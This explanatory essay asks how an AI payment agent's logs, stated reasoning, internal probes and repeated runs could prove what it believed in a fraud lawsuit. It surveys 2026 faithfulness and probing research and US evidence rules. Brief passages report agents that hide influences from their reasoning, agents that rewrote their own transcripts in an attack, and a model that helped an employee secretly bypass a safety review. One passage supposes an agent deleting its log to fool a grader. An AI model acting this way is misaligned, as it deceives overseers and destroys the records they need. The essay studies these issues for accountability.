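Some experimental agents store experience in their weights as they work, so their memory is also a form of training. Ding and colleagues describe systems that put these changes in small add-on modules, which limits the damage from a bad update but leaves no record of what caused the update. If the slate agent had learned the blog's advice this way, the investigator would have no note to find. The firm would need copies of the module from before and after each update so that someone could test when the behaviour first appeared.

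Finding the exact training document a belief came from will rarely decide who is liable. If the developer's tests had shown that the model tended to explain away failed name checks, those results would be much stronger evidence against the developer than any of the millions of pages the model might have learned this from.

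## Do an agent's stated reasoning and internal states show what it believed?

Before it paid the thief, the building firm's agent wrote that the new bank details were already confirmed and that the name check had probably failed because of spelling. A complete log proves that the model produced those words. But they express a belief in the functional sense only if the agent would have stopped had it concluded that the check failed for another reason, and the log does not prove that.

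To look into what an agent believed, an investigator could test how well the model's stated reasoning usually reflects what drives it, give the same model version further choices, or read the model's internal activity. Researchers published a good deal on each method in 2026, but they mostly used quizzes, games and short factual statements, which are simpler than a night's work in an accounts department.

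### Planting a hint

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it accurately states what influenced the answer. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

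Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023 and found that models followed such cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that appealed to what the user seemed to want. This is worrying for firms, because a clerk who tells an agent "I'm sure this account is fine" could change its answer without the agent's stated reasoning mentioning the remark.

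Part of this variation comes from the grading. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three graders to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, the second used the same search and then a panel of AI judges for the cases it missed, and the third was a single AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model | Phrase search | Search plus AI panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
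|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the panel and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. The graders applied different tests. The phrase search looks for any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. Lawyers will likewise argue over whether a mention is enough if the agent's reasoning about the timber payment opens by mentioning the clerk's assurance but then gives spelling as the reason to pay.

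Given these acknowledgement rates, a court also could not rule out the clerk's influence just because the agent's reasoning omits the assurance. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% probability that the clerk's assurance swayed the agent, and assumes that the reasoning never credits an assurance that had no effect. If models acknowledge such influences 69.7% of the time, the omission lowers that probability to about 23%. If they acknowledge them only 25% of the time, it lowers the probability to about 43%.

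### What the reasoning text can still prove

An agent's stated reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper on OpenAI's website, argues that most practical purposes don't require establishing that reasoning is fully faithful, and that it is better to ask how much an observer can detect from it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

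Planted-hint tests mostly catch agents leaving things out of their stated reasoning. They give much less reason to doubt a passage in which an agent states an inconvenient fact. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did this when they wrote that the target was outside their authorisation. If an agent's reasoning contains the words "name check failed", the model had that information and produced its next steps with those words in its context.

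In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's reasoning text influences its choices. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When they inserted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's choice followed the inserted text.

They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a direction. Typically, its preferred choice stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the reasoning announced a choice, and in 752 of them the preference had settled before the announcement, usually by hundreds of words. The later reasoning may therefore have mostly justified a decision the model had already made. The timber agent's remark about spelling could be such a justification. To find out, an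 investigator could cut the saved reasoning just before the remark, force a choice between paying and stopping, and repeat this many times.

Tests of whether a decision depended on the stated reasoning are easy to get wrong. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that disrupting the format of the reasoning changes a model's behaviour even when the content doesn't matter, so tests that scramble the text exaggerate how much the decision depended on it. Replacing the passage with neutral filler is a fairer comparison, and in that study it showed that decisions had a modest but reliable dependence on the reasoning.

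Errors can also arise in working out what the agent had decided. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the measured rate of mismatches between stated and actual decisions varied tenfold depending on whether researchers guessed the stated decision from free text or had the agent write it in a marked field. With the marked field, agents mostly did what they had said they would do. Their mistake was drawing conclusions that did not follow from their reasoning. A firm could easily avoid this ambiguity by requiring its agent to enter "pay" or "stop" in a field before it acts.

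### When only the answer or a summary survives

The firm may not have the full reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw text, and other providers of closed models have since done the same. Practices differ and change, so a firm that expects to rely on this evidence should check whether its provider stores the full text, for how long, and who can obtain it.

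*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) suggests how much evidence a firm loses by keeping only final answers. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In another 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither, and in 0.5% it did so only in the answer. A firm that saved only the answers would therefore have a record of the hint's influence in about a third of these cases, compared with nearly nine in ten if it had saved the reasoning too. A summary of the full text might preserve more than the answer does, but its omissions are hard to detect without the original.

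### Asking the agent why it did it

Suppose the accounts manager opens the agent's chat window the next morning and asks why it paid. The reply will be much weaker evidence than reasoning written before the payment, though it will read like testimony. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a model produces such an explanation in a separate computation that starts from the decision already made, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever drove the decision. The model may construct a plausible story instead. If the manager opens a new session, the model may not have the night's documents in its input.

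A good explanation is not evidence of good judgement. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on identifying authors by age, then told them the right answers and asked them to explain their reasoning. The model that described its own bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. The wording of a question can also change the answer. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), rewording a situation changed what models reported about their internal states, although the states themselves, measured by function, stayed the same. If a manager asks an agent, "You thought the details were confirmed, didn't you?", a "yes" is very weak evidence of what the agent believed.

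Models might still have information about themselves that outsiders lack. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), however, reports that a model trained to explain itself can produce explanations that match its behaviour better than the ones it was trained on. That result depends on special training, so a party relying on an agent's explanation would have to show that the agent had received that training.

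People misreport their reasons too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 finding that healthy people routinely give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants did not notice the swap and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and those they gave for their actual choices.

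Courts hear human testimony about reasons anyway, but they can compare it with what the person did and wrote at the time, as the judges in the Quoine case did with Maxime Boonen's account of his fallback price. A witness also has some memory of the event, can be cross-examined for hours, and risks prosecution for lying. A lawyer can cross-examine a chatbot too, but it faces no penalty for lying, and its answers may change just because the lawyer rephrased the question.

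Research on people treats reports of information that someone was attending to during a task as a different kind of evidence from explanations of why they made a decision, which require further inference. This distinction carries over well to agents. American hearsay rules make a related distinction, admitting a person's statement of their current intention more readily than a later statement of what they remember believing. It is reasonable to ask the timber agent whether the bank replied "no match", because anyone can check the answer against the log. Its answer to "Why did you pay?" is useful mainly for suggesting what to test.

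Karvonen and colleagues built a system that does this kind of testing automatically. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed two quantities from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, which is good evidence that the names had misled it. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the system traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". An investigation typically cost a dollar or two. An investigator could test the timber agent's explanation in the same way.

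### Inferring a degree of belief from many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer what a model believes from a whole set of answers rather than any single statement, and then check whether the inferred belief predicts answers they have held back.

The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment had scored higher. The researchers used 16 separate prompts for each case, three to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at given odds.

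The researchers then assumed that a single hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers. It runs from 0 to 1 and represents the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they used this formula:

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* × logit(*z*)

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The number *α* reflects how readily the model answers yes, and *β*, which must be positive, reflects how strongly its choice depends on its belief. If a model's answers were inconsistent with one another, no value of *z* would predict them well.

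For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of held-back answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models' numerical estimate of the probability supplied more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the researchers described a decision as a bet.

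The formula also separates what an agent believes from how much risk it will take. Let *z* be the timber agent's degree of belief that the account is fraudulent, let "yes" mean stopping the payment, and set *β* to 1. If *α* is 0, an agent that puts the chance of fraud at 25% stops the payment in 25% of runs. If *α* is 2, an agent with the same belief stops it in about 71% of runs. The first agent is no more mistaken about the account than the second, but it must be more confident of fraud to be as likely to stop the payment. If the firm had told the first agent to avoid delays no matter what, a court should blame that instruction rather than a false belief.

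An investigator could ask similar questions of a copy of the model that paid the thief, but should first give the copy the saved input and the saved reasoning up to the moment before the payment. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. A copy without the saved input and reasoning therefore shows what the model tends to believe, which may not be what the agent believed that night.

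The bigger limitation is that each of these tests involved a single decision between two answers. A payment agent makes dozens of linked decisions and may never consider whether the account is genuine. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of models and agent software and found that agents may keep acting when researchers withhold the decisive evidence. They reacted more strongly when the person making the request contradicted the evidence than when the evidence was missing. An agent's payment is therefore poor proof that it believed anyone had verified the account.

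### Two competing answers inside the model

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for beliefs in models' internal activity during reasoning. They gave models false statements such as "the capital of France is New York" and then asked for the capital. As each model reasoned, they copied its internal activity at many points into a separate run, which turned the activity into words. They measured how dominant an idea was, such as Paris or New York, by the share of these outputs in which it appeared.

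The score is Paris's share minus New York's, so it is positive when Paris dominates. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the median score on such questions was 0.45 without a false statement. It fell to −0.22 when the statement came from an anonymous Reddit post and to −0.40 when it came from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The source's credibility thus affected the model's internal activity as well as its words, which is relevant to whether an agent gave a suspicious email too much weight.

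The researchers also amplified the idea that had lost. This moved the model towards the corresponding answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. That is evidence that these ideas influence the model's answers, although the shift did not always change the final answer. Models could also estimate how dominant an idea was in their own activity, choosing correctly among three levels 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This may be a sign of real self-monitoring, but reports that are wrong about half the time would not help much in establishing what an agent believed.

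Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as an idea that guides the model's response, whether or not the model treats it as true. Their method works best when two clearly different ideas compete, so it would have more trouble separating "this account is the merchant's" from "this account is a thief's" than separating Paris from New York.

### Finding a direction for truth

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. To build one for truth, they feed the model many short statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." At the end of each statement, they record the activity in one of the model's layers as a long list of numbers, *h*. They then find a list of weights, *w*, that best separates the true statements from the false ones:

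Pr(true) = *σ*(*w* · *h*)

The function *σ* converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights *w* define the *truth direction*, and a new statement scores higher the further the activity it produces lies along that direction.

Early results were encouraging. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, 2025) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Australia." The probes failed on all six topics with an older model, Llama-2-7B, but beat chance on all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They also failed on a model with random weights, so they were detecting something the 70B model had learned in training.

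Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found more ways for probes to fail. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that was nearly perfect on plain statements scored close to 0 on negated ones, so it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of only presenting the statement, also changed the truth direction. A probe trained on counting cities in lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

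The last failure is the most serious for legal evidence. An agent has to work out that "the new account belongs to the timber merchant" from a note, a bank's reply and a policy, rather than recall it from training, so this belief is more like the counting tasks than like the location of Paris. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and probes may work better on the far larger models that companies now use. Anyone who offers a probe reading in court should still first test the probe on the same model, using similar payments where the truth is known.

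Other tools for reading a model's internal activity have also performed poorly on ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three such tools and asked it to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's response. With any of the tools, its predictions were no better than when it read the transcript alone. The tools often showed that the relevant idea and the behaviour were both present, but hardly ever that the idea had caused the behaviour.

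Using a probe also requires the model's weights, which developers of closed models do not normally hand over. Run records rarely contain the model's internal activity, but an investigator who has the weights and the exact text can recompute it quite closely.

### Does a model believe what it says in a role?

Companies often give their agents a character, such as a cheerful salesperson or a tough negotiator. Like an actor, an agent playing a role may say things that it does not otherwise treat as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied this by having models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted the false idea that light travels through an invisible "ether".

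They used a truth probe to see whether the role moved such claims towards the model's internal "true" region, on a scale where the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and recorded whether it stood by the claim. A further test checked whether the model used the claim in later reasoning. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

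| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

*Emergent misalignment* is a broad shift towards harmful attitudes after narrow training, such as on bad medical advice. Its row uses different false claims from the other two rows, and the 0.28 is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the contrast with ordinary role-play is large. A written instruction made the model identify itself as the character every time but barely changed the model's internal signal for truth.

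If the merchant's sales agent tells a customer that a stack of pine is oak, the statement may reflect the agent's instructions more than what it treated as true. If the agent had read the inspection report, dropped the claim when challenged, and a well-tested probe of its internal states had classified the claim as false, the customer would have decent evidence that the agent was playing a role, and would want to know who gave it that role. If the agent instead defended the claim and priced the stack as oak, an honest mistake would be more likely.

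The probe adds only a little to this. In the historical roles, the model stood by about 7% of claims with a low probe score and 27% of those with a high one (one standard deviation below and above the average). Even with a high score, it was more likely to back down than not. After the misalignment training, some claims showed the opposite mismatch, with strong effects on behaviour but little change in the probe score. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that probes may detect how plausible or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

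### How much each kind of evidence could prove

Imperfect evidence about an agent can be enough in most civil claims, where a fact need only be more likely than not. None of these methods alone comes close to proving a fact beyond a reasonable doubt, but they could help a manager accused of fraud to raise a doubt if repeated tests suggested that the agent had treated the thief's account as confirmed.

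| Evidence | In a civil claim | In a prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the act that states a fact | Often enough to show that the agent had the fact, and some evidence that it used it | Strong support if the inputs and later steps agree |
| Reasoning that leaves a fact out | Weak evidence that the fact had no influence | Cannot exclude the influence |
| Explanation after the act | Suggests what to test | Suggests what to test |
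| Repeated choices by the same model version, from the saved input and reasoning | Can tip the balance | Support for other evidence, or a source of doubt |
| Truth probe | Minor support, if tested on similar cases | Too unreliable to carry much weight |

These are judgements about the science. Whether a judge would let an expert present it to a jury at all is a separate question.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence than a single method, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose the reasoning text, the repeated choices and a probe reading are each three times as likely if the agent treated the account as genuine as if it did not. If the odds start even, any one of them raises the probability that it did to 75%. All three together raise it to about 96% if their errors are independent (odds of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1). If all three merely reflect the word "confirmed" in the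 agent's note, the probability stays at 75%.

The agent's stated reasoning, probe readings and choices almost inevitably depend on each other to some extent, because they all come from the same model reading the same text. An investigator can reduce this dependence by taking the probe reading before the agent writes its remark about spelling, and by repeating the choices with the note reworded. The log of inputs and tool results is more independent, since most of it comes from outside the model. If the reasoning mentions a successful name check but the bank's reply reads "no match", the court should believe the bank's reply and treat the reasoning as evidence of the agent's mistake.

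Disagreement between what an agent wrote and what its copies estimate can also be informative. If the agent wrote that the details were confirmed, but copies that started from the same point estimated a 40% chance of fraud, the agent's written confidence is suspect, and the copies' estimate could support a negligence claim.

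## Will a court trust the record, and what happens if it is missing?

The timber merchant's best evidence against the building firm is one entry in the payment agent's log that records the bank's "no match" reply. To put it before a jury, the merchant's lawyer must show that the log is genuine and that the rule against hearsay doesn't exclude the entry. The lawyer may also have to show that anything in the log resembling an expert's opinion is reliable. If the firm no longer has the log, the parties will argue instead about who lost it and why.

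A claim for $48,000 would probably go to state court, because federal courts generally hear state-law disputes only when the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Most states have modelled their evidence rules on the federal ones, so the federal rules are still a reasonable guide.

### Proving that the log is genuine

To *authenticate* an item under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. An employee who knows the logging system can usually supply that evidence. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can also describe the process or system that produced the item and show that it gives accurate results. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of testifying.

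*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on the *Texas Law Review*'s website, found only 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication by this second route. The courts held the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in 12 of them. Among the failures, a Mississippi court held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating, because the accompanying certificates did not address the system's accuracy. A New York court excluded a whole category of spreadsheets of encrypted messages, because the government's certificate did nothing to establish where the information came from or how reliable it was. A firm that wants to use its agent's log as evidence should therefore have someone who can explain which software wrote each entry and how often that software drops or shortens entries.

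Courts have little experience with AI agents' records yet. At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a tutorial for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, still reported no order that directly addressed the authentication of an agent's log.

The merchant may suspect that the firm has doctored the log, since text is easier to fake than video. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has a working draft of a Rule 901(c) for items that generative AI may have fabricated. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee is holding the draft in reserve because courts have rarely encountered the problem. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed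 had faced a deepfake challenge, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

As drafted, Rule 901(c) would not cover a log that an employee had edited by hand. It might cover a transcript that the agent itself had rewritten, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack, but the challenger would need evidence about that particular transcript. Evidence that other agents had altered theirs would probably not be enough.

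Even a genuine log can mislead, because somebody decided in advance what it would contain. ComplexDiscovery lists some of those decisions: whether to save a tool call with its result, whether to log every request or one in a hundred, whether to store a prompt or only its hash, and whether to record the model version. In the tutorial, an imaginary student argues that operators design an agent's log to support their own defense. Under questioning, the student concedes that most of these choices are about cost and debugging, but maintains that people designed the log. The merchant's lawyer should therefore ask for the logging settings along with the log.

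### Is machine output hearsay?

*Hearsay* is an out-of-court statement offered as evidence that what it asserts is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. Under Rule 801, only a person can make such a statement. A federal appeals court therefore held in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) that a marker and coordinates Google Earth had generated automatically were not hearsay. The bank's automated "no match" reply should not count as hearsay for the same reason.

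Much of a run record avoids the hearsay rule in another way. The merchant offers the thief's email, which falsely said that the merchant had new bank details, to show what information the agent had. The hearsay rule doesn't apply because the merchant isn't offering the email to prove that what it said was true. This helps anyone trying to prove what an agent believed, because false statements are often the most important ones in the log.

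Some entries do contain human assertions. Suppose the clerk typed "the manager has approved these invoices", and a party offers the entry to prove that the manager approved them. The merchant can probably use it against the firm, because the rules let a party use statements that its opponent's employees made about their work. The firm can't use that rule to offer its own clerk's words. It would probably rely on the exception for regularly kept business records, but a judge can refuse to apply the exception if the merchant shows that the source or the method of preparation was untrustworthy.

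According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so the hearsay exceptions would also apply. The Advisory Committee doubts that hearsay is the right tool, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

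In the timber case, Bellin's proposal would sensibly limit how the jury could use any testimony from the accounts manager that "the agent told me the details were confirmed". The jury could use it to understand why the manager approved the payment, but not as proof that anyone had confirmed the details, unless an exception applied.

### Proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702, an expert's opinion must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. These requirements also cover any AI tool the expert used, but they do not clearly cover AI output presented without an expert, such as a facial recognition match offered by an employee who only ran the software. According to the National Law Review, a party offering an AI-generated projection of damages usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic.

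Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The committee published one version for comment in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026.

| | August 2025 version | May 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it | The same, but only if the evidence is "a product of artificial intelligence" |
| Test | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out in the rule |
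| Is an expert needed to get it admitted? | The text did not require one | Ordinarily yes, with other proof allowed "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Notice to the other side | Not mentioned | Required, early enough for a fair chance to respond |
| Exception | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a court may accept without proof |

The committee had been studying AI evidence since October 2023. Most commenters on the first version thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some thought a rule was premature. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties not to use experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered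 that "the status quo already allows this".

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to send the revised rule forward until technical experts had examined the text at a meeting scheduled for October. It also agreed that the new version would need another round of public comment. The *Texas Law Review* essay gives December 2029 as the earliest date the rule could take effect. Even that now looks optimistic, because Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

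If the rule ever took effect, it would exclude less of a run record than its title suggests. An employee can report that the bank replied "no match" without giving an expert opinion, so neither Rule 702 nor Rule 707 should apply to that entry. Whether Rule 707 applied to the agent's estimate of a 70% chance of fraud would depend on what the merchant wanted to prove with it. If the merchant used it to prove that the account was fraudulent, the estimate would look like an expert opinion and have to pass the test. But the merchant might only want to show that the agent had produced a warning before it paid, and for that purpose the estimate is just a fact about what happened.

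The reliability test matters far more for the methods that investigators use afterwards, such as truth probes, repeated choices by copies of the model, and AI summaries of long transcripts. The committee's draft note would have judges ask whether anyone had validated a method in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators had tested it, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, although studies showing a low error rate could justify admitting it. A truth probe validated only on statements about cities would fail the reliability test in a dispute about payments. An expert who offers the same probe today has to satisfy Rule 702, so delaying Rule 707 does not make such evidence automatically admissible.

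### What it takes to check a claim about an agent

A judge who admits a log has decided only that the jury may consider it. The jury still needs to know what the log can prove. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrow a method from financial auditing to answer this. They call a claim about an agent *auditable* if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

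- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails at once. An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that even one action broke the policy. It is *supported* if the records cover every action in the period and show that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the missing record.

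Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". They narrow this to the claim that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve, in advance, a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the permissions, and a mail gateway records every delivery.

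In State A, the auditor has only the agent's settings. These include an approval step and let the agent email any outside address. They do not record what the agent sent in March, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim is true.

**State B.** All three records match for one email on 4 March. The server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. This email complied, but the claim covers every email that month.

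In State C, the agent's log for an email on 6 March records a confirmation click in the chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the server's log has no permission that covers it. If that log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim, because the policy required a permission from the server and a click recorded by the agent's own software doesn't count as one.

**State D.** Another email also has no permission in any surviving record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The permission may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a separate failure.

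**State E.** The agent's log is signed, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, and every signature is valid. The log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, someone may have removed the entry, or a person may have used the same account, so the verdict on the fourth email is again undecidable.

### An independent record, a specific approval and a complete log

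Zhao and colleagues draw three conditions from this example. To support a claim about everything an agent did, an auditor needs evidence that would expose an unrecorded action, usually from a record that the agent does not write. If the policy requires approval, an independent record must tie each approval to the particular act, including details such as the recipient. The auditor must also check separately that the log is complete, because a log that nobody has altered may still have gaps.

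The proof behind these conditions starts with an agent's log that contains two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two that month, or it may also have sent a third without approval and not recorded it. An auditor who reads only this log can't tell which happened, so a verdict of "supported" would be wrong in one of the two cases. Signatures don't help, because the two signed entries are identical either way. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. A chain of hashes over the log caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

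The bank keeps an independent record of the timber payment, but independent records of what the agent treated as true are rarer. The bank may have its "no match" reply, and the mail server may have the thief's email, but neither can show whether the software passed them to the model. The company that runs the model might be able to show this if it keeps inputs for long enough, since every input passes through its servers.

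Zhao and colleagues invented the example's records for teaching and have not tested the method on a real agent. Their proofs assume that the independent records are accurate and that the team running the agent cannot control them. In the example, however, one firm owns all the systems, so the method protects against a careless team but not against a senior manager who can alter every log.

An auditor can stop at "undecidable", but a court has to decide the case. It may find that the lost permission probably existed, because the person who normally approved such emails was at work that hour and had approved all the others. If the evidence is evenly balanced, whoever has the burden of proof loses, and in the timber case that is usually the merchant.

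Even a complete log cannot show what the person who approved an action understood or intended. Zhao and colleagues treat this as something the records cannot establish in any version of their example. In State B, all three records match, but they do not show whether the user opened the attachment. In State C, the user may have meant to send the email and known nothing about permissions. ComplexDiscovery notes that firms often log an approver's name but not the time between showing the request and receiving the approval. Recording that time would help, because two seconds is too short to read a contract, but a long pause might only mean that the approver was away. A prosecutor who accuses a manager of fraud still needs the manager's messages, bank records and testimony.

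### When the firm has lost the log

Under American law, a party's duty to preserve evidence begins when it reasonably expects a lawsuit. For the building firm, that might be the day the merchant rings to ask about the missing money. The firm then has to suspend any routine deletion that would destroy relevant records. The preservation letter that 15 attorneys general sent to OpenAI left no doubt that OpenAI's duty had begun, but a company can have the duty without receiving a letter.

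Preserving the record is harder with agents because the developer or a logging service may hold part of it, each with its own deletion schedule. If the firm has a contractual right to obtain those records, a court may treat them as within the firm's control. The firm should request them immediately, because a request in the sixth week is too late if the developer deletes data after 30 days.

In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic information. The judge works through several questions:

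1. Should the party have preserved the information because it expected or was already involved in litigation?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is the information impossible to restore or replace?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case, or did the party intend to keep the information from the other side?

If the bank still has its "no match" reply, the firm may face no consequences for losing its own copy. The agent's written reasoning is much harder to replace, because rerunning the agent may produce different text.

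If a careless loss harms the merchant's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the merchant tell the jury about the loss. Harsher penalties require a finding that the firm acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation". The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the firm (an *adverse inference*), tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or enter judgment against the firm without a trial.

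The intent requirement dates from 2015. Before that, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference for mere negligence. The drafters reasoned that a party that carelessly loses evidence may have lost something that would have helped it. How strongly a missing log suggests damaging contents depends on how often people delete logs on purpose. If a storage fault destroys one log in ten, whatever they contain, a missing log is no more likely to have been damaging than any other. If firms also deliberately delete half of the damaging logs that survive the fault, a judge who initially puts the chance that a log was damaging at 50% should raise it to about 85% on learning that the log is missing.

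The rule gives victims little protection when they can't prove why a log disappeared. Some states are more generous. New York's highest court accepted in 2015 that careless destruction can justify an adverse inference if the other side shows that the lost evidence was relevant to its case.

If an agent deleted its own log to mislead an automated grader, no person would have intended to deprive anyone of evidence, and a court would again have to decide whether to treat the agent's purpose as the company's. A claimant could more safely argue that the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the log because it let the agent edit it, but that argument alone supports only the milder measures.

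Rule 37(e) also does not penalize a firm that never saves tool results, or that deletes them every night before anyone expects a dispute.

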